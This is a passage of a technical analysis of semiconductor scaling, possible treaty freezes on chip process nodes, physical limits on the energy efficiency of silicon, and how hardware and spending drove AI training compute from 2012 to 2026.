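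For A14, however, TSMC promises a 28% increase in SRAM density, to about 48 million bits per square millimetre. The starting point seems right, since TSMC reported 37.4 million for a 2 nm test chip at the 2026 VLSI Symposium, and 48 ÷ 37.4 is 1.28. If A14 arrives on schedule with that memory, SRAM density will grow by about 9% a year from 2025 to 2028, faster than chip density as a whole. On-chip memory nearly stopped shrinking in the five years to 2025, but it may shrink faster over the rest of the decade.

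AI chips need a lot of SRAM because an accelerator that cannot keep data close to its arithmetic circuits has to fetch it from memory outside the chip, which takes more time and energy. TSMC also plans to stack SRAM on A14 chips from 2029. Stacking adds memory without shrinking the cells, so a node freeze would not necessarily prevent it on older nodes.

### Stacking the two types of transistor

Digital circuits pair two types of transistor. One conducts when its gate voltage is high and the other when it is low, so in a steady state one is always off and very little current flows. The two types now sit side by side. The next planned step is to stack one on top of the other in a structure called a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET.

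Perfect stacking would halve the area of each transistor pair, but the wires and contacts also take up room, so the real saving would be smaller. Even a full doubling between A14 in 2028 and a first CFET node in 2032 would raise density by only 19% a year, less than half the old rate.

In June 2026 Samsung presented CFETs with three sheets for each transistor type and gates that repeat every 42 nanometres, which it described as the tightest spacing so far that might be suitable for industrial use. Intel built inverters, the simplest logic circuit, from CFETs with gates 45 nanometres apart and power connections on the back. The inverters worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt. If a fab builds the lower transistor first, the heat needed to make the upper one can ruin it. IBM made a lower transistor that survived more than 900 °C.

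An inverter has two transistors and an AI chip has around a hundred billion, so much work remains. In its 2022 road map, imec expected the first CFET node in about 2032 and channels made of materials only a few atoms thick in about 2036. TSMC's published plans run to 2029 and include only ordinary sheet transistors, which is consistent with imec's dates. imec has since made transistors from two of the thin materials, molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide, on full-size wafers. Their contacts repeat every 50 nanometres, which is close to the spacing in today's chips, but a commercial node would have to meet many other requirements.

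### What a node freeze would give up

Most AI chips do not yet use the most advanced nodes that a freeze would permit. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which began shipping in 2026, use a 3 nm node. If governments froze nodes at the end of 2026, Nvidia could still move to N2P and, on TSMC's figures, do the same work with about a third less power. TSMC also expects its capacity for 2 nm chips to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). A freeze might therefore hardly affect the supply of AI computing for the first two years or so.

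After that, the main loss would be energy efficiency. TSMC expects logic cells for data-centre chips to be 2.3 times as efficient on A12 in 2029 as on N3P, a refined version of N3E. N2P is about 1.56 times as efficient as N3E, so its gain over N3P is probably somewhat smaller. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 for the nodes that a freeze would ban. But logic uses only part of an accelerator's power. If it uses 60%, and the rest goes to memory and communication that do not improve, the whole accelerator would do about 25% more work per joule on A12 than on N2P. This estimate is rough because TSMC's 2.3 includes gains from better design, some of which would still be possible under a freeze.

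Under a node freeze, that loss would matter most to developers who have enough money for more accelerators but cannot get power for them. Developers who can buy all the electricity they need would lose little. An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt for five years, including cooling, uses about 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,500 at 8 cents each. If A16 cut that cost by a fifth, the owner would save about $700, less than 3% of the price of a $25,000 accelerator. A developer with a fixed grid connection would gain more, because it could use the saved power to run more chips.

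A freeze would also have to define what counts as a new node, which has become difficult. According to figures from the VLSI Symposium, Intel's 18A-P runs 9% faster than 18A at the same power, or is over 18% more energy-efficient at the same speed. That is about as much as A16 offers over N2P, yet Intel treats 18A-P as an enhancement of 18A, and 18A designs work on it. TSMC plans a similar refinement of N2P, called N2U, for 2028. With the newer version of NanoFlex, N2U should be 23% more efficient than plain N2P. If a treaty allowed N2U but banned A14, A14's efficiency lead over the best permitted process would shrink from 50% to about 22%.

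A treaty could set a minimum for measurable distances, such as the spacing between gates or wires, rather than rely on node names, which are only labels. That would stop most gains in density, including small ones such as TSMC's A13, which shrinks A14's dimensions by about 3% and its area by 6%. But it would miss improvements like 18A-P, which come from better transistors at the same spacing. To stop those, inspectors would need to know a great deal about how each fab makes its transistors, and chipmakers guard that information closely.

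Banning the newest equipment, High-NA scanners, would not be enough either. TSMC plans no node through 2029 that needs them, whereas Intel intends to use them for 14A. A ban on new ones could therefore hurt Intel while TSMC carried on with A14, A13 and A12.

The date of a freeze matters for the same reason. In December 2026, Intel had backside power in volume production and TSMC did not. A freeze that limited each company to what it was already producing in volume would make Intel the only chipmaker allowed to use backside power, and TSMC would lose A16 just before production began. Taiwan would be very unlikely to accept that. The obvious compromise is to let TSMC finish A16, but then Samsung could ask for an exception too, and Intel could ask to keep 14A.

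## How far silicon chips can still improve

Silicon chips don't appear to be close enough to a physical limit to make a negotiated freeze unnecessary. The most detailed estimate is that chips of today's general kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than in 2023. At recent rates of progress, they would reach that limit in the late 2030s.

### Landauer's limit

Erasing information produces heat. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0, whatever its value was before. Two possible states become one, so the circuit's entropy falls, and its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum in 1961:

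energy per erased bit ≥ k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Markov puts the minimum at room temperature at about 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules and reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. For example, an AND gate turns two input bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

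Current chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 250 million times that minimum.

A computer that never erased information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. Such a computer is called reversible because it keeps enough information to run every step backward. Markov describes superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero, that used less energy than the limit, but they apparently do not work at large sizes. He also doubts that reversible logic would save much energy in conventional chips, which lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them.

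### Deriving the 200-fold estimate

A real transistor needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion can flip a bit. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E ÷ k_BT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, limiting errors to roughly one a day takes about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, or 80 times Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues allow a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The low end looks optimistic, since about one switch in 1,400 would go wrong.

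The paper then counts the switches in one operation on 4-bit numbers, the shortest format that seems usable for training neural networks. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch each time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real chips also need control logic. The H100 appears to have about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit multiplier as the simplest design would, so the upper figure of 3,000 includes a tenfold overhead and assumes that every transistor switches. Multiplying the number of switches by the energy per switch gives the energy per operation, which implies a ceiling between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

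Wires set a separate ceiling. Each switch also has to charge at least one wire, so the energy per operation is at least:

number of wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

The table gives the range for each input and how much the answer changes from one end of that range to the other.

| Input | Range | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 33-fold |
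| Switches, or wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 100-fold |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 15-fold |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 10-fold |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 36-fold |

For wires alone, these ranges give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The paper states 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but multiplying its own inputs gives the figures here, and its discussion of leakage also uses about 10¹⁹ for the upper end.) Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that drew each input at random from its range and added the energy for switching to the energy for wires. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

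That figure is for 4-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The simulation's standard deviation was a factor of about five, so a fair range is 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

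### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the 200-fold gain depends on better manufacturing. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the voltage is about 0.25 volts instead of today's 0.7, the wire per transistor is 49 nanometres long instead of 240, and the wire's capacitance per unit length is about a third of today's. Charging one wire would then take about 127 times less energy. Shorter wires and better insulation account for a factor of 16, and a node freeze would prevent most of that reduction. Lower voltage accounts for the remaining factor of eight. Designers can lower the voltage on an existing node, but the chip then runs more slowly.

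Ho and colleagues based the pessimistic end of their ranges on the industry's 2022 road map, which projected much less improvement. By 2037, the spacing between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres and the voltage would fall to 0.6 volts, while wire capacitance would not improve. On those figures, the energy to charge a wire would fall by a factor of only 1.7. Engineers could therefore stop making progress long before they reached the physical limit.

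The estimate of 200 may also be too high because it ignores leakage. This is reasonable at today's voltages, because on the paper's figures 80 billion FinFETs would leak only about a hundredth of a watt. But a chip running at 0.1 volts needs a threshold voltage below that, and lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.05 volts multiplies leakage about 15,000 times. The same chip would then leak more than 20 watts, while all of the H100's arithmetic would take less than 4 watts at the estimated limit. Ho and colleagues leave a proper treatment of low-voltage leakage to later work.

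The estimate also covers only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, as much energy as the logic uses for about 500 operations. Unless a chip reuses each number many times, memory will account for most of its energy use, however efficient the transistors are.

But the estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out technologies such as analog circuits, memory that can do arithmetic, carbon nanotube wires and reversible logic. If any of these worked at scale, the limit would be higher.

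### How much of the 200 is gone

The best accelerators since the H100 have used little of this room for improvement. The table compares them at 16-bit precision. The first two efficiency figures come from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Room left below the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 207-fold |
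| Meta MTIA (2024) | Up to 2.1 trillion | About 140-fold |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 1.7–2.2 trillion | About 130- to 170-fold |

The Rubin row is less certain because its power figure, 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, comes from AgentWiki, a secondary source. NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each GPU. As a check, NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including everything else on the site. That is 1.6 trillion operations per joule, so the chip alone must do at least slightly better.

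From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 16 bits grew by only about 5% to 12% a year, while designers put their effort into shorter numbers. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is almost nine times its 16-bit speed. At 4 bits, Rubin does 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, which leaves room for a further 240- to 310-fold improvement before the ceiling. Going from 16 bits to 4 brought a large gain, but designers can't repeat it many times because few bits are left to remove.

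### A forecast that GPUs will stop improving by 2035

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives an earlier end date. It fits a simple equation to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

speed ∝ cores^0.92 × process size^−0.40

Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by another 32%. One forecast extends both trends until each reaches a limit. In that forecast, transistors stop shrinking at or before 0.7 nanometres, which is the thickness of the thinnest fin made at the time and not much more than the width of a silicon atom. Designers can then still add cores by making each one simpler, until a core has too few transistors to work well. The median date is 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on cores. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, not counting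 the special matrix circuits that do most AI work.

Chips entered that final range well before 2027. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in December 2023, according to a table from Epoch AI, and NVIDIA lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin. Part of the increase comes from using more silicon. AgentWiki says Rubin has two compute dies, each the largest size a scanner can print, so each die does about 6.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, almost the same as the H100.

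The 32-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has already levelled off for a given amount of silicon. But that doesn't show that the chips have reached a physical limit, because AI customers no longer pay for 32-bit speed. Rubin is 30 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, and 13 times faster at 16 bits than Nvidia's A100 was in 2020.

A deeper problem with the dates is that the model uses the node's name as its measure of transistor size. Epoch AI knew that these names were not real dimensions, but found that they had closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension. Its median guess for the limit is 1.5 nanometres. TSMC's A14, due in 2028, is nominally 1.4 nanometres, so by this measure it would already be past the limit, even though the gates on current chips are still almost 50 nanometres apart. The model also ignores stacked chips. Progress may well slow around 2030, but this forecast is weak evidence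 that it will.

### Chips, factories and software

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare how much hardware can still improve with the room for improvement elsewhere, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

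| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | How they get there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip technology of today's kind | 2 | The 200-fold estimate |
| Chip technology near Landauer's limit | 6 in total | 10 erased bits per 8-bit operation |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | A 100 times larger share of energy for AI, and 3,000 times more energy from solar power |
| Software | 13 | Comparison with human learning |

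The first row repeats the 200-fold figure, so it doesn't independently support it. The second row seems too high for ordinary logic because it assumes every bit is erased at Landauer's minimum, with no margin for errors. A safety factor of 80, as in the example of one error a day, would remove almost two of the six orders of magnitude.

For software, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. They guessed that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, which leaves five orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then add 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives studying, learn from poor material and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. The resulting range is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13, and it is a guess built on other guesses. But even if software had only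 the first five orders left, that gain would be 500 times as large as the 200-fold gain in chips.

### Do limits cap AI near human level?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know. Nothing grows exponentially forever, and the writer expects several limits to arrive at about the same time. Moore's law is slowing down. A shortage of data limits what better algorithms can achieve, because AI developers already use much of what people have written. Producing new knowledge takes experiments, which are slow, and simulations contain only what their designers already know. The world is also too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much.

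The experiments seem to be the most serious of these obstacles. The argument about computing is weaker, because it shows that growth must stop somewhere but not why it would stop near human level. Commenters on the essay pointed out that people learn from far less data than AI does, so better algorithms must be possible. They also noted that the human brain is limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and by a skull that has to fit through a birth canal. The writer conceded that the section on algorithms was the weakest, but replied that much of the brain's learning may have happened in advance, through evolution.

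Rough arithmetic also suggests that silicon's limits won't cap hardware at human level. If the brain uses 12 watts and a person does 10²⁴ operations of learning in 30 years, the brain performs about 9 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about 60 times better than the H100 at 16 bits, but only about a third of the ceiling for silicon. Estimates of the brain's computing could be wrong by orders of magnitude, so this comparison proves little by itself. Even if chips stayed less efficient than the brain, an AI could run on more of them.

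The opposing argument is that predicted limits usually turn out to be wrong. Markov gives an example from lithography. A standard formula for how sharply light can focus implied that 193-nanometre light could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Engineers distorted the masks and lit them at an angle, and kept using the same light down to the 22 nm node and beyond. Features are larger than node names suggest, but the engineers did get past the supposed limit. Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong, such as a 2004 road map for quantum computing that projected 50 quantum bits by 2012. Markov blames such forecasts on assuming solutions that nobody had developed yet.

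The writer Veedrac argued in 2021 that devices could get much smaller and denser than claimed limits suggest, and that density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's review of that argument, found that the evidence favoured the view that Moore's law was in trouble. Logic was still shrinking, but on-chip memory had stalled more badly than Veedrac foresaw. The road map's date for its smallest wire spacing had slipped from 2028 to 2033. There was little further news of most of the new kinds of memory that had looked promising in 2021, and Veedrac concluded that new nanotechnologies fail even more often than expected. Ordinary memory chips, however, had improved faster than predicted.

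Most of the limits that engineers got around applied to only one method, such as one way of printing chips, while Landauer's limit applies to any machine that erases bits. The 200-fold estimate falls somewhere between these two kinds of limit. A new material or a new kind of circuit could raise it, but Veedrac's review suggests that nobody should count on either arriving soon.

### Sixteen years at the recent rate

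Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain takes:

ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years

Chips would reach the ceiling in about 2038, 16 years after the H100's release. The date depends only weakly on the height of the ceiling, since a 40-fold gain would take 11 years and a 1,000-fold gain about 21. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubles every three years, which would mean 23 years instead of 16. Veedrac's review cites an estimate by the AI model Claude of a 2.9-fold gain in about four years, which implies 20 years. Nvidia's 16-bit performance grew by 12% a year or less between the H100 and Rubin, and at that rate chips would take at least 47 years to reach the ceiling.

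AI might shorten these times by doing the research. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI takes over the design and research work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML and produces better chips, which then run better AI. How much time this saves depends on how much of the research is thinking. Testing a new process requires making wafers, which take months to pass through a fab. If half the time goes to thinking and half to waiting for wafers, AI that thinks ten times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.8, cutting sixteen years to about nine. Even infinitely fast AI could only halve the time, to eight years.

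AI should speed up circuit design more than manufacturing, because designers can test most of their ideas in simulation. It would therefore reduce the overhead in control logic first, while shorter wires and better insulation would still depend on advances in manufacturing. A freeze on new process nodes would slow these manufacturing advances but not the improvements in design.

### Physics as a substitute for a freeze

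The limit on chips' energy efficiency only weakly limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At the efficiency limit, the same work would take about $15 of electricity. If chips also became almost free to make, the total cost could fall about 2,200-fold, to little more than the cost of the electricity. Chips will not become free, but cheaper manufacturing and lower profit margins could keep reducing prices after efficiency stops improving.

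Algorithms would also keep improving during the wait. If their efficiency continued to triple each year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, a given AI capability would need 43 million times less computation after 16 years. That trend may not last, but even 16 years of it would use up fewer than eight of the 13 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for software improvement.

A physical limit around 2038 therefore can't replace a freeze for anyone who expects dangerous AI before then. It also wouldn't limit the number of chips. By this estimate, a performance freeze would have to forbid roughly a further hundredfold improvement in efficiency, or a little more, over the best chips of 2026. A violator who secretly developed better chips of the present kind could gain no more than that, but this limit is too high to reassure the countries that comply, since a secret programme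 that kept up the recent improvement of 40% a year would be more than five times ahead after five years.

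## AI computing from 2012 to 2026, while transistor scaling slowed

*The Transistor Cliff*, published in Asterisk in 2023, argued that slower hardware progress could nearly stop the growth of AI training well before silicon reached its physical limits. One of its scenarios "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers had kept increasing their computing power by buying many more chips, and chip designers had found large gains that depended only partly on smaller transistors.

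### The 2023 forecast

The article began with a finding from 2020 that ten times as much computation lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11%. Steady improvement therefore takes exponentially more computation. The amount available for one model is:

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that it delivers in practice. The largest models already took about six months to train, and the article assumed that companies would not wait years for one model, so further growth would have to come from more processors or faster ones. The article predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by about 2030, and it assumed that their cost had been flat or rising since 28 nm.

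Memory looked like an even tighter limit. Over 20 years, the peak speed of processors had risen 90,000-fold, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, had risen only 30-fold. At 60% utilisation, a six-month training run would spend about 2.5 months moving data. If bandwidth kept growing at the old rate and developers let that time no more than double, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, by the article's calculation.

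Those caps look too low even on the article's own assumptions. A thirtyfold gain in 20 years is 18.5% a year, so faster memory alone would give a 3.3-fold gain by 2030 and an 18-fold gain by 2040. Letting the transfer time double should have roughly doubled both figures.

| Scenario | Growth from 2023 to 2030 | Growth from 2023 to 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory limits training | 3 times | 17 times |
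| Chip speed stops rising in 2030 | 100 times, for speed alone | No further gain in speed |
| Memory improves at least tenfold | 100 to 1,000 times | Perhaps 100,000 times |
| Earlier growth in training compute continues | 631 times | No figure |

The article was too optimistic about chip speed. It used a 128-fold gain by 2030, but its stated doubling time of two years gives only an 11-fold gain in seven years. The article also said that a stall in scaling might lead either to an "AI winter" or to faster progress from less predictable sources, such as better algorithms.

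### Why memory did not stop training

Training compute is a better test of the forecast than GPT-5's release date alone, because OpenAI can call any model GPT-5. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 25 times as much, so by 2025 training compute had already passed the memory scenario's cap for 2040.

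Each accelerator has its own memory, so doubling the number of accelerators doubles their total memory bandwidth. This weakens the article's conclusion that memory transfers would take too long for a company to simply run more processors in parallel. Accelerators also have to exchange results, which lowers utilisation, but developers have still connected 100,000 of them.

Training also reuses data heavily. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it needs about 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes:

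operations per byte = 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3

A matrix with about 900 rows is therefore large enough. Large language models use matrices with thousands of rows, and as they grow, arithmetic grows faster than memory traffic. Answering a single user requires more memory traffic per operation, because the chip multiplies each matrix by one column of numbers and does only about one operation per byte.

Chipmakers also paid for better memory. In 2023 the most advanced stacked memory cost $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory, and one article described that price as an obstacle. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The memory problem mostly made accelerators more expensive.

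The article recognised that keeping up the earlier growth would take many more chips and far more money, but it underestimated how much developers would spend. Developers bought the chips, and flat transistor costs did little to discourage them because transistors are a small part of an accelerator's price.

Its account of chip design was also too narrow because it relied on Epoch AI's model of GPU speed, which leaves out the matrix-multiplication circuits behind much of the progress since 2012.

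### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared Nvidia's 2012 K20X chip with its H100. Peak speed for running AI models rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second, a 1,015-fold increase. Dally attributed the gain to four factors, which multiply to exactly 1,000. The shares below are logarithmic.

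| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy and needs smaller circuits. On a 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers with fractional parts takes 3.7 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules. The 8-bit circuit is also 27 times smaller.

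Complex instructions reduce the share of a chip's energy that goes to overhead. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. One 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead uses 95% of the energy. An instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, which cuts the overhead to 21%. With 8-bit numbers, the overhead is 16%.

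Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip two of every four weights (the numbers a neural network learns) if the developer has set those two to zero. Other models get no speedup, and the H100's peak for them is 2,000 trillion operations a second.

The thousandfold figure therefore compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2023 on a network with half its weights set to zero. For 16-bit training without sparsity, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was at 32 bits. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own article about the talk, repeats the claim that manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so it has some interest in crediting design.

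### How much did manufacturing contribute?

A commenter on Nesov's essay estimated that, if the number format stays fixed, speed per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, with about 1.25 coming from density and about 1.1 from chip design. Over ten years, density would contribute a factor of 9.3 and design 2.6. Dally's breakdown is almost the reverse, with 2.5 from manufacturing and 12.5 from instructions.

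Dally and the commenter disagree less about the total gain than about how to divide it among its causes. Without shorter numbers and sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain shrinks to 1,000 ÷ (16 × 2), or about 31-fold. The commenter's rates give a 20- to 24-fold gain in a decade, and some of the difference may come from larger chips, since Dally counted speed per chip, not per unit of area. A new node makes room for more arithmetic circuits, and matrix instructions let the chip use them without wasting most of its energy on overhead, so either improvement would have been worth much less alone.

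Dally's other figures suggest that 2.5 is too low a value for manufacturing. At 45 nm, a circuit that multiplies and adds 16-bit numbers occupies about 0.003 square millimetres and uses 1.5 picojoules per multiply-add. The H100 needs the equivalent of 273,000 such circuits to do 10¹⁵ operations a second at 1.83 gigahertz. At 45 nm, they would use 750 watts and cover 820 square millimetres, about the area of the largest chip a scanner can print. That would leave no room for memory or control logic, so no 45 nm chip could have matched the H100, however good its instructions were.

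Two other estimates are similar. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth equivalent to 35% a year, very close to the commenter's total. Epoch AI put the growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, or sixfold in a decade, before adding the gains from matrix circuits and shorter numbers. A fair guess is that manufacturing made chips between 2.5 and 9 times as fast over the decade, depending on how much of the improvement one credits to it.

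### Gains that designers can have only once

Much of the thousandfold gain came from removing waste, and less of it remains. If overhead takes 16% of the energy, eliminating it would let the chip do only 1.19 times as much arithmetic per joule. Chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, so at most two more halvings remain. Sparsity can increase further only if models still work well with more of their weights set to zero.

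Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has a peak speed of 20,000 trillion operations a second, five times the H100's, according to a later version of Dally's slides published by the National Academies. Using 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 2, doubling the silicon another 2, and manufacturing improvements 1.2, which multiply to 4.8. Doubling the silicon makes a chip faster but not more efficient. Over the 12 years to the B200, performance rose 5,000-fold but efficiency only 1,250-fold, so power use per chip must have quadrupled.

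Chips can still become more energy-efficient without a new node. Dally described a test chip, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, that performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. That is at least five times the estimate for Nvidia's Rubin, which uses a 3 nm node. The test chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. A full accelerator also has to fetch data from off-chip memory, so it would gain less.

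Dally also suggested storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Adding the numbers then becomes harder, because the chip has to convert the logarithms back first, but it can do part of that conversion once for a whole sum. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so developers would still be adopting some of them years after a freeze began.

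### A 12 nm design that competes with 5 nm chips

*Defying Moore*, a study in the journal Communications of the ACM, examines how far design can make up for an old node. It first estimates how much an existing design would gain from moving from 12 nm to 3 nm. The model divides a program's running time into the shares limited by memory (m), arithmetic (c) and delays (d):

speed-up = 1 ÷ (m ÷ s_m + c ÷ s_c + d ÷ s_d)

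Each s is the factor by which that part gets faster. Memory bandwidth does not depend on the processor's node, so s_m is 1. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the chip and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. For large language models, the study uses m = 0.26, c = 0.64 and d = 0.10. If delays improve with the square root of the number of circuits, the result is:

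1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise this only to about 3.3. The researchers checked the model against two real Nvidia chips, and it overestimated the newer chip's advantage on five of six programs. The true gain from a new node may therefore be even smaller for the programs they studied.

They then designed a 12 nm chip called Galileo. Its many small processors keep data close by and send it directly to one another, instead of repeatedly fetching it from distant memory. One version has nearly the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7 nm A100. In simulation, it ran six standard AI programs 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and trained them 2.2 times as fast, on average, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. If those figures are right, the A100 was using only about two-fifths of its peak speed.

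A larger version of Galileo ran the programs 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 and trained them 1.1 times as fast. It was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the test set and the program most like today's large models. The researchers attribute this to the H100 switching to 8-bit numbers during the task, which a 12 nm chip could also do.

These results are promising for designers on old nodes, but nobody has manufactured Galileo, and the study compares a simulated chip with real ones. Software is also a major hurdle for any rival to Nvidia, according to the study. The larger version of Galileo is already the biggest chip a scanner can print, so it could not grow to match anything newer than the H100. Designers on 5 nm or 3 nm could use the same ideas and move ahead again. A node freeze would leave room for perhaps one or two generations' worth of better design before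 everyone ran out of space for more circuits, as the 12 nm chip has.

### More chips and longer training runs

From 2012 to 2023, the computation used to train the leading AI models grew about 100 million times, according to Asterisk. If each chip became 250 times as fast at training, more chips and longer runs supplied the remaining factor of 400,000. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 30% of the growth, and better manufacturing alone accounts for 5% to 12%.

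The balance between better hardware and larger budgets has stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these two factors gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute even though the periods differ. Better price-performance therefore supplies only about a quarter of the growth, and larger budgets supply the rest.

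BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor report, reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year from 2019 to 2025. Both the number of chips in each supercomputer and the performance of each chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

Faster supercomputers account for only half of the fivefold annual growth, which leaves a factor of 2 a year. Epoch AI lists longer training runs as a source of growth but gives no rate for them. Longer runs cannot account for the whole factor, because if their length had doubled every year for six years, it would have grown 64-fold, and a six-month run today would correspond to a three-day run in 2020. Developers probably also gave single runs a larger share of the biggest machines, used numbers with fewer bits and raised utilisation.

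Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and better methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot upgrade during the run. If effective computing grows by a factor of G each year, a run that starts L years before the date achieves:

result ∝ L × G^(−L)

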